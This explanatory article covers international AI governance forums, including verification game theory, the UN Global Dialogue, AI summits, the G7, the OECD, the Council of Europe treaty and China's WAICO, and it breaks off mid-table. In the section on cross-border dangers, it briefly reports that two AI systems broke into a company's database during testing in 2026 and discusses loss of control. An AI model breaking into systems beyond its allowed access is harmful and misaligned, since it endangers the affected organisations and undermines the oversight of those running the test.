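# International forums for AI safety: shared norms, verification and crisis coordination

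## Why would states need to agree about AI, and why does verification matter?

International forums for AI safety are the meetings, institutions and communication channels through which governments jointly address the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They range from United Nations dialogues open to every country to a direct line between two governments. These forums are meant to help governments agree on rules for developing and using AI, check whether others follow those rules, and talk and act when something goes wrong.

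### How frontier models are made

Most of the concern centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. One such model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems usually did a single job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers build these models. They set up a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training algorithm changes those strengths, known as weights, whenever the network makes mistakes on its examples, so the model gains its abilities through training rather than from rules programmers write by hand. The finished model is essentially a very large file of weights, and anyone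 with a copy and suitable hardware can run it.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips (processors specialised for these calculations). In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Inference is the computation the chips do each time somebody uses the trained model. Newer "reasoning" models go through long intermediate steps before they answer, so inference now takes a larger share of the computation. A rule that covered only training would therefore miss part of what makes a model powerful.

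Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. Engineers often count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The chips sit in data centres that are hard to overlook. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest one it tracks, at New Carlisle in the United States, can supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI bases this estimate on evidence such as satellite images and permits, and expects such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about four times in five. Data centres worldwide hold some 20 million AI chips,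 and Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, expect that number to double roughly every nine months.

Data and algorithms also go into a model, but they are easy to copy and hide. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, so most proposals for checking AI agreements start with them. Counting chips is an imperfect check, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a powerful one (distillation) and get much of its ability cheaply. They can also split a training run across several sites.

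### Dangers that cross borders

A government can regulate companies on its own soil, but it has much less say over models that foreign companies train, and those models can still cause harm within its borders. Cyberattacks are the clearest example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software, and criminals and state-linked attackers already use such tools. The risk from biological weapons is less certain. Several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, but nobody knows how far the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds attackers back. If a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can recall them and users anywhere can remove the safeguards, so a release that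 one country permits can put all the others at risk.

In a loss of control, AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Later in 2026, two AI systems broke into a company's database while being tested, Satariano and colleagues reported.

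That event was an AI incident, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. It also shows how an accident could be mistaken for an attack. If the database had belonged to a rival state's defence ministry, officials there would have seen an intrusion from abroad, with no quick way to tell a runaway test from an attack ordered by a government. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) observes that victims of cyberattacks often cannot establish who is attacking them, and concludes that attackers go unpunished. For the same reason, an innocent government would struggle to clear itself.

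Racing makes the other dangers worse because developers in a hurry have less time for safety. Harack and colleagues also describe two ways an AI race could lead to war. Rivals may come to find the cost of the arms race and the threat from each other's weapons harder to bear than a war, or a state that expects to fall decisively behind may strike while it still can. No government can end a race by itself, because slowing down alone gives the other side the lead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group behind that study, notes that countries might refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same. States may also have commercial reasons to agree. Common rules helped civil aviation and merchant shipping expand worldwide, and AI companies that sell across borders could benefit in the same way.

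### Rules, checks and channels

A *forum* is a place where governments discuss a problem, whether or not they agree to anything binding. A *norm* is a shared expectation of conduct, with or without legal force. A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds its members under international law.

*Verification* is any process by which the parties to an agreement assess one another's compliance. Harack and colleagues call the state that is showing its compliance the Prover, and the state or body checking it the Verifier. Under a mutual agreement, each state takes both roles. Some checks need no help from the Prover, because states can observe rivals without their consent using satellites and other tools, which are called national technical means. Inspections require the Prover to grant access.

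*Enforcement* is the response to a breach. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can compel states to honour an arms control agreement. States generally rely on reciprocity instead, so if one side stops complying, the other does too. A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding between rivals, such as advance notice of a test or a Cold War-style hotline. It can be useful where no agreement exists and need not be verifiable.

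How much verification an agreement needs depends on how visible a breach would be and how much damage a hidden one could do. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century had no inspection schemes because nobody could hide a fleet under construction. States concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators had spent decades solving the problem of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously.

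AI does badly on both counts, because its strategic value may be very high and a person standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating without special tools. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for which experts built a device that told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, a measurement any trained inspector could repeat. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will turn out to be harmful. Inspectors who look closely enough to settle the matter may also see military secrets. There are also few precedents outside nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in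 the rest of arms control since the Second World War.

Shared norms, verification and crisis coordination depend on one another. A limit on training compute gives verifiers something specific to check, unlike a promise to develop AI responsibly, so states have to write rules with verification in mind. If a check finds something odd, governments need a channel to ask whether it was a breach, an accident or a faulty reading before they react. Without verification, governments using that channel in an emergency would have to take claims on trust, such as a report that a rogue AI system is now offline.

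### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, can each restrain their most dangerous AI work or race ahead. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that harms both states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) weighs these two effects against each other, and the numbers combine them. Suppose first that neither state can see what the other is doing. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's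 dilemma.

Now add verification. With probability *p*, B discovers A's cheating in time and restarts its own programme, which leaves both racing. Otherwise A gets away with it. A cheat can therefore expect

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*.

Restraint is worth 3, which is more than the expected value of cheating whenever the chance of detection, *p*, exceeds 1/3. An inspection system that misses many violations is enough here, because a state that cheats gains only 1 if undetected and loses 2 if caught. If undetected cheating is worth 10, perhaps because a short lead in AI brings lasting military dominance, the expected value of cheating is 10 − 9*p*, and *p* must exceed 7/9, or about 78%, for restraint to be the better choice. Much of the disagreement about whether AI agreements can work stems from which of these two situations governments believe they are in.

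The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyses a fuller game with the same structure. The payoffs are 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for mutual racing, 3.2 for successful cheating and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances, which give a threshold of about 32%. This percentage is not a forecast, because the payoffs are illustrative and Gan offers no evidence that states value the outcomes this way.

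In Gan's model, how quickly monitoring must find a violation to deter it depends on how long the trailing country would need to catch up. At the start of a pause, that country would need 12 months of secret work, and monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a violation is enough to deter it. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, however, and after two years the same country could catch up in under six months. Monitoring would then need to find a violation in about 15 months on average.

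Inspections that deter cheating also do not fully protect a state from it. If inspections have a one in three chance of detecting cheating, a state that cheats anyway will succeed two times out of three, and a government that could not survive being overtaken will want much better odds. But inspections cost money, which limits how much checking it can ask for. In the simple example, mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each state than mutual racing, so neither would pay more than 2 for inspections.

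Even with good detection, two states may both race on suspicion alone. If A is convinced that B is already racing in secret, A gains nothing by holding back. Verification therefore also matters because it lets an honest state show that it is honest.

### What the example leaves out

The model's first omission is false alarms. If two compliant states face a false alarm with probability *q*, and it sets off the race, restraint is worth 3 − 2*q* and the detection chance needed to deter cheating rises from 1/3 to (1 + 2*q*)/3. That is 40% when *q* is 10% and 50% when *q* is 25%. A more sensitive detector may raise both *p* and *q*, so it might not make the agreement any more stable. A channel for states to query an alarm before acting on it would help more.

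The example also assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. An inspection system with a one-in-two chance of catching a cheat deters a state that values undetected cheating at 4, but not one that values it at 10. Since nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI would be, negotiators would have to design the checks around their rival's private guess about it.

Treating each state as a single player is also a simplification. Private companies build most frontier models, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' supercomputers had outpaced those of governments and universities. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle site and the AI company Anthropic as its user. A firm could break its country's pledge without the government knowing, and the other side would struggle to distinguish this from deliberate cheating.

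The two states in the example also meet only once. Real governments deal with each other for decades, and one that expects future bargains has more to lose by cheating, so restraint is easier to sustain than in the example. Adding more states makes it harder. If each of ten members has an independent 5% chance of cheating, the chance that none does is only about 60%, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that one defection can give the others a reason to follow.

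## What can the United Nations do about AI safety?

Restraint gets harder to sustain as more states join an agreement, and the United Nations has 193 members. Most of its work on AI goes through the General Assembly, where each member has one vote and resolutions on what governments should do are only recommendations. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but it has only 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision. No UN body inspects AI developers or data centres. The UN's main forum on AI is a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

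### From an advisory body to resolution 79/325

In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* warned that the benefits of AI were going largely to a handful of states, companies and individuals, and said governance should spread those benefits as well as contain the risks. The body's final report, in 2024, recommended a new policy dialogue at the UN.

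That September, member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. They decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and negotiated the details in New York from January 2025. The draft was not explicitly limited to non-military AI until June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

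The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning...* (2025) provides for governments and other participants to meet for up to two days a year to discuss international cooperation and share best practices on AI. The stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to close digital divides. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of seven subjects. The others are capacity gaps, the social and economic effects of AI, the compatibility of national approaches, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source models.

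The resolution does not empower the Dialogue to write binding rules, test models, inspect data centres or respond to AI incidents. The United Nations says it deliberately chose not to make the Dialogue a negotiating forum so that every country can take part on an equal footing. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. The Secretary-General must support the Dialogue from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions.

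The Dialogue's exclusion of military AI leaves a large gap, because the same chips and models serve civilian and military purposes. A government could put a worrying project outside the Dialogue's remit by moving it to its defence ministry.

### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The organisers collected views during the first half of 2026 and received 1,532 written submissions. According to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a release from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means developing the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

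The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argue that safe AI is impossible without trained regulators, auditors and incident responders, and that many Asian countries lack them. Rules about frontier models are of little use to a government that cannot evaluate those models. But capacity-building also covers cheap access to computing power, which does not by itself improve safety. The submissions came from whoever chose to write in, so they are a poor guide to general opinion.

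The United Nations counted more than 3,000 participants at the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 4,200 participants and 170 countries. The organisers grouped the seven subjects into four themes: opportunities, divides between countries, safety, and human rights.

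Guterres opened by asking for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Setting the Scene*. Governments did little with this request in their own statements. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars published by EJIL: Talk!, found very little in those statements about a forum that could stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. It also found a split over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked them explicitly, while Japan's statement and the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. The scholars thought the Dialogue could deliver commitments on only one recurring theme, universal access to the technology.

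The United States took part at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page Summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces its four areas of "emerging convergence":

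- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
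- Governing AI takes cooperation between governments, companies and other institutions, and the UN is well placed to host it because every country belongs.

None of the four mentions tests or limits for frontier models, although safety had topped most groups' lists. The four are also the Co-Chairs' own observations, which no government has to accept. According to the Summary, as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", all of which a treaty would have to settle.

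The more concrete results from Geneva were mostly about children and development. Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would release systems that children can access only with child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. He also announced a network of centres for AI capacity-building, for which more than 20 states had nominated institutions, and promised proposals for a Global Fund for AI. UN agencies relaunched an online catalogue of their AI projects. In the United Nations' transcript of the closing day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official says that 66 UN entities have 623 initiatives, only 87 of which involve more than one entity.

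### The road to September 2027

The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as Co-Chairs. The resolution requires them to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Their task is harder than that of the 2026 Co-Chairs, who could describe what they had heard without needing governments to accept a shared text.

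That text then feeds into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, where member states may also decide whether the Dialogue continues. The resolution provides for annual meetings but specifies only the first two. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, whereas the scientific panel's members serve until February 2029.

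The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) urged the UN to treat the two Dialogues as one process and to use the months between them to consolidate areas of agreement. Bąk and colleagues wanted the Geneva meeting to close with a short list of workstreams, named people in charge of each and a reporting cycle, and feared it would otherwise be merely symbolic. Even a modest common understanding could help safety. If governments agreed on what counts as an AI incident, or on which dangers a developer should test for, later agreements on verification and emergencies could build on those terms.

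### Peace, security and military AI

The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, so governments discuss military uses elsewhere, mainly in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The table shows how support has varied by subject.

| Date | What the General Assembly decided | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Create the scientific panel and the Dialogue | no vote | | |
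| December 2025 | Hold informal exchanges on military AI | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| December 2025 | Demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| February 2026 | Appoint the panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Widen access to AI and oppose its monopolisation (committee vote on a Russian draft) | 79 | 57 | 42 |

The United States voted against both December texts and the February appointments. France, Russia and the United Kingdom also voted against the nuclear text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, so four of the Security Council's five permanent members opposed it. These votes show that a text can win a large majority in the Assembly without the support of the states whose conduct matters most. The four governments may still want humans to control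 nuclear weapons, since the text also looked ahead to the weapons' total elimination and they may have objected to that.

PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that by October 2026 the United States was arguing that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military AI. The EU and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, insisted on human control. Supporters of regulation are looking to a summit on responsible military AI in Nairobi in April 2027.

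The Security Council has debated AI but has not agreed on a common position. At its September 2026 meeting, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Because both countries hold a veto, the Council cannot adopt a binding decision that either of them opposes.

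The Russian draft in the table leaves out military uses, and the full Assembly takes it up in December 2026. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relies on a Russian diplomat to explain why Western governments objected, chiefly to the parts on sharing technology and development aid. Wider access had looked like the most promising theme in Geneva, so the vote suggests that agreement can shrink quickly once delegates have a text to consider.

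### Does every country need a seat?

Supporters of a UN role point first to the countries that other forums leave out. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* cites the World Economic Forum's figure of 118 countries that are not party to any significant international AI governance initiative. People in those countries still use models built abroad and can be harmed by them. CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* argues that the UN's value lies in its legitimacy, because it is the only forum where every country can help shape the rules. The practical argument for broad membership is that developers could escape an agreement among a few producers by moving to a country outside it, and that a government is more likely to enforce rules it helped write.

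Getting 193 states to agree is difficult. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called it "almost impossible" on stage in Geneva. The deputy head of the ITU thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

The Assembly can appoint a scientific panel by majority vote, as it has done over American objections, but it cannot force the United States to open its data centres to inspectors. The United States was one of two countries that voted against the panel, and an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, AP (2026) reported. That limit matters because the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500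 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%, according to an estimate by the panel that Tanner and colleagues cite.

Some UN officials would rather work through technical standards, which need no treaty. In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models (large models that developers use to build many applications), and the standard's backers are turning it into a testing system. Stokel-Walker cautions that whoever writes the benchmarks also decides what counts as safe, and notes that Chinese institutions lead much of this work. Relying on standards may therefore move the political dispute into the standards committees without settling it.

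Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) lists limited funding as another weakness, alongside US-China rivalry and the lack of enforcement. The UN names four contributors that helped participants from developing countries attend the first Dialogue: a Southeast Asian foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. By comparison, Guterres put private investment in AI infrastructure in the previous year at almost half a trillion dollars. A two-day conference needs little money, so limited funding is a much smaller problem for the Dialogue as it stands than it would be for a UN body that had to hire engineers to test frontier models.

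*The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that governments have no shared aim for AI and have not decided whether they want to speed it up, constrain it or share it out. Democracies and autocracies have long fought over privacy and censorship online, but they shared an aim set by the internet's architects, that networks everywhere should be able to connect. In Komaitis's view, the Dialogue avoided conflict by giving less attention to contentious matters such as mass surveillance and military use, and those disputes will move to places where fewer countries have a voice.

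Rivals can agree on safeguards without sharing a common vision, however. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. In 1953, two hostile powers held nuclear capability, and such an agency looked politically impossible. It was operating four years later because the United States and the Soviet Union had each decided that it was better to see the other's activities than not. The precedent supports inspections more than universal membership, since two governments made the decisive choice. Neither the United States nor China shows much interest today in opening its AI laboratories to an international body.

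Dividing the work between the UN and smaller groups may be more realistic. Brookings' *Should the UN govern global AI?* argues that the UN should bring together more countries than any other forum can and widen access to AI, while smaller groups continue their own work. After the Advisory Body's report leaked, Kerry (2024) similarly argued in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* that newer networks on AI policy and safety were more agile than a UN structure placed on top of them. One speaker in the 2026 discussion compared the UN to an orchestra conductor. The participants doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantial until the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models whose weights anyone can download.

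## What do the AI summits, the G7, the OECD and other groups of states do?

Small groups of states can agree faster than the 193 members of the UN, and several were working on AI before the Global Dialogue existed. They range from a yearly summit with no permanent staff to a new organisation in Shanghai with a founding treaty. None can order a government to restrain a frontier developer. They still matter for safety because governments use them to try out definitions and reporting schemes, and because any later verification agreement will need a forum that the countries with the most computing power will join.

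### The AI summits

The United Kingdom started the series of AI summits with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, it gave states a place to discuss the challenges of civilian AI, especially its most advanced forms, while a separate series of meetings dealt with military uses. The summits have no charter, secretariat or fixed membership. Each host chooses the guests, sets the agenda and leads the drafting of a declaration, which is not legally binding, and each government decides whether to sign it.

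At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 dropped "safety" from its name but kept it on the agenda, alongside innovation and inclusion. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

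France moved the agenda further from safety at its AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, giving much of the programme to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed the closing statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance used his speech to warn against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

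India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. GPAI (2026), a partnership of governments whose ministers met alongside the summit, described India's ambition as putting AI at the service of humanity and inclusive growth. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had rejected global governance of AI during the same summit, so endorsing the declaration evidently committed a government to very little.

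Support for the declarations grew as their subject moved from the dangers of frontier AI to economic benefit. The change of subject explains only part of this growth, because the American government changed between Seoul and Paris, and India invited far more countries than Britain had. The wider agenda is also reasonable, because governments without frontier developers gain little from a meeting about testing frontier models and may be more willing to support safety rules in a forum that also helps them use the technology. But the United States and China have not both signed another summit text devoted to frontier dangers since Bletchley.

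Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists the summit's two priorities as prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safety is again half of the official agenda, although safe use is a narrower subject than safe development. The Swiss minister Albert Rosti also wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue, which the summits have always lacked. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of the preparations and plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on the event, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit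 on artificial intelligence* (2026), so anything the Swiss set up will soon depend on another government's interest.

### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty or secretariat. Members decide by consensus, and the presidency passes to another country each year. The G7's declarations are political promises. Its main work on AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI.

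France held the latest summit at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026 and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders, a move that Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting minors online. Their other discussions of AI focused on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. A new version of the Hiroshima reporting framework had come out in May, around the time of a meeting of G7 digital ministers, but the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts.

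Incident sharing would suit the G7 in some ways. After an accident such as the 2026 break-in during a test, allied governments could learn how it happened and look for the same weakness in models at home. The G7 includes the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. But it would miss incidents at Chinese laboratories unless China, which is not a member, chose to report them. The G7 also has no staff to receive and compare reports, so that work would probably fall to the OECD.

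The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich democracies, with a large permanent staff. Its council works by consensus and can adopt decisions that bind members, but its 2019 AI Principles are only a recommendation. OECD staff run the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which companies describe how they manage the risks of their systems, and maintain a classification of AI incidents that they would like more governments to use. Without a shared classification, one country might count near misses and another only serious injuries, and nobody could compare their figures. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise made the same point about American states, and noted that California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident.

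The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. It admits countries from outside the OECD, such as India and Singapore, on the basis of what members call shared values. China is not a member. The GPAI council last met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs, and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members. The work plan includes live data on AI computing capacity, analysis of AI agents and a policy toolkit for members and non-members. None of this work is binding on members, but the data on computing capacity could help a later verification scheme, since inspectors would need a baseline to compare their findings with.

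### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone further and written a binding treaty on how governments use AI. Its Framework Convention requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Work on the treaty began in 2019, and the Council of Europe lists the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Australia among the non-European countries that helped draft it.

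The convention opened for signature in September 2024. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), bringing the total to 20 states and the EU. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have signed. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but has not signed the convention (Bird & Bird, *UK signs first legally-binding international treaty governing the safe use of AI*).

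To be bound by the treaty, a state that has signed must also ratify it, which usually means getting approval at home. On 23 October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed only one ratification, by the EU. According to Computing's *UK signs AI agreement with EU and USA*, the convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In October it still needed four more ratifications and could not enter into force before February 2027. This is slow but not abnormal. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which has the same threshold, took 31 months from opening to entry into force. The AI convention will have been open for 31 months in April 2027.

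The exemptions limit the convention's value for frontier safety more than the delay does. The text in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) excludes national defence altogether. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption would normally cover a company's training of a frontier model and much of its internal testing.

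Public authorities and companies acting on their behalf must comply with the treaty, but each state decides how to deal with the rest of the private sector, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's main obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". This freedom probably made it easier for the United States to sign. It also means the treaty may impose few obligations on private developers in the countries where most of them work.

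### The G20 and China's new organisation

The G20 brings together 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. The United States, China, India and Russia all belong, so it covers nearly all of the world's AI computing power with about a tenth as many members as the UN. In 2019 its members adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's, so China and Russia endorsed ideas from a body they do not belong to. But the G20 works by consensus, has no secretariat and cannot bind its members. The United States boycotted the last leaders' summit, in Johannesburg in November 2025. It then took over the presidency and scheduled the next summit for mid-December 2026 in Miami.

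China has founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point action plan that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a road map for AI development and governance. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO has its seat. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) states that WAICO's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system, although Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony.

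According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the founders included Russia, Brazil and Serbia, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Iran, Viet Nam and others joined later, bringing the total to 38 by mid-August. No G7 or EU country has joined.

Anna Sytnik, a member of Russia's expert council on BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), describes how WAICO will work in her commentary *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. If all 38 members vote, a proposal needs 26 votes, so China can be outvoted. But China has other sources of influence, because the secretariat will be in Shanghai, the agreement creates no permanent independent body of scientific experts, and nothing limits the share of the budget that one donor may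 provide. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and members must settle disputes by consultation, without binding arbitration.

The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it and WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries (Yicai, 2026). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru (2026) also dates the agreement itself to 26 November, but that may be the date of the Russian decree.

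Supporters of WAICO can make a good case about access to AI. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presents WAICO as a stronger voice for developing countries and points to 5,000 training places offered to them. Sytnik adds that the UN can produce general principles but does not provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. Researchers at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, see the offer as a political attempt to win acceptance for an alternative to human-rights-based AI governance.

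Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought that WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought that few African countries had taken part, which seems inconsistent with the ten that signed. Their doubts about commitments look justified so far. The training places, and a weather-warning system that China has promised to 30 countries, help governments use AI but do not help them find out whether a frontier model is dangerous. That could change, because RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions, and standards can include safety tests.

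| Body | Members | Legal force | Safety remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Countries the host invites; over 80 endorsed the 2026 text | None | Main subject in 2023, one of several since |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU taking part | None | Voluntary company code; talks on incident sharing |
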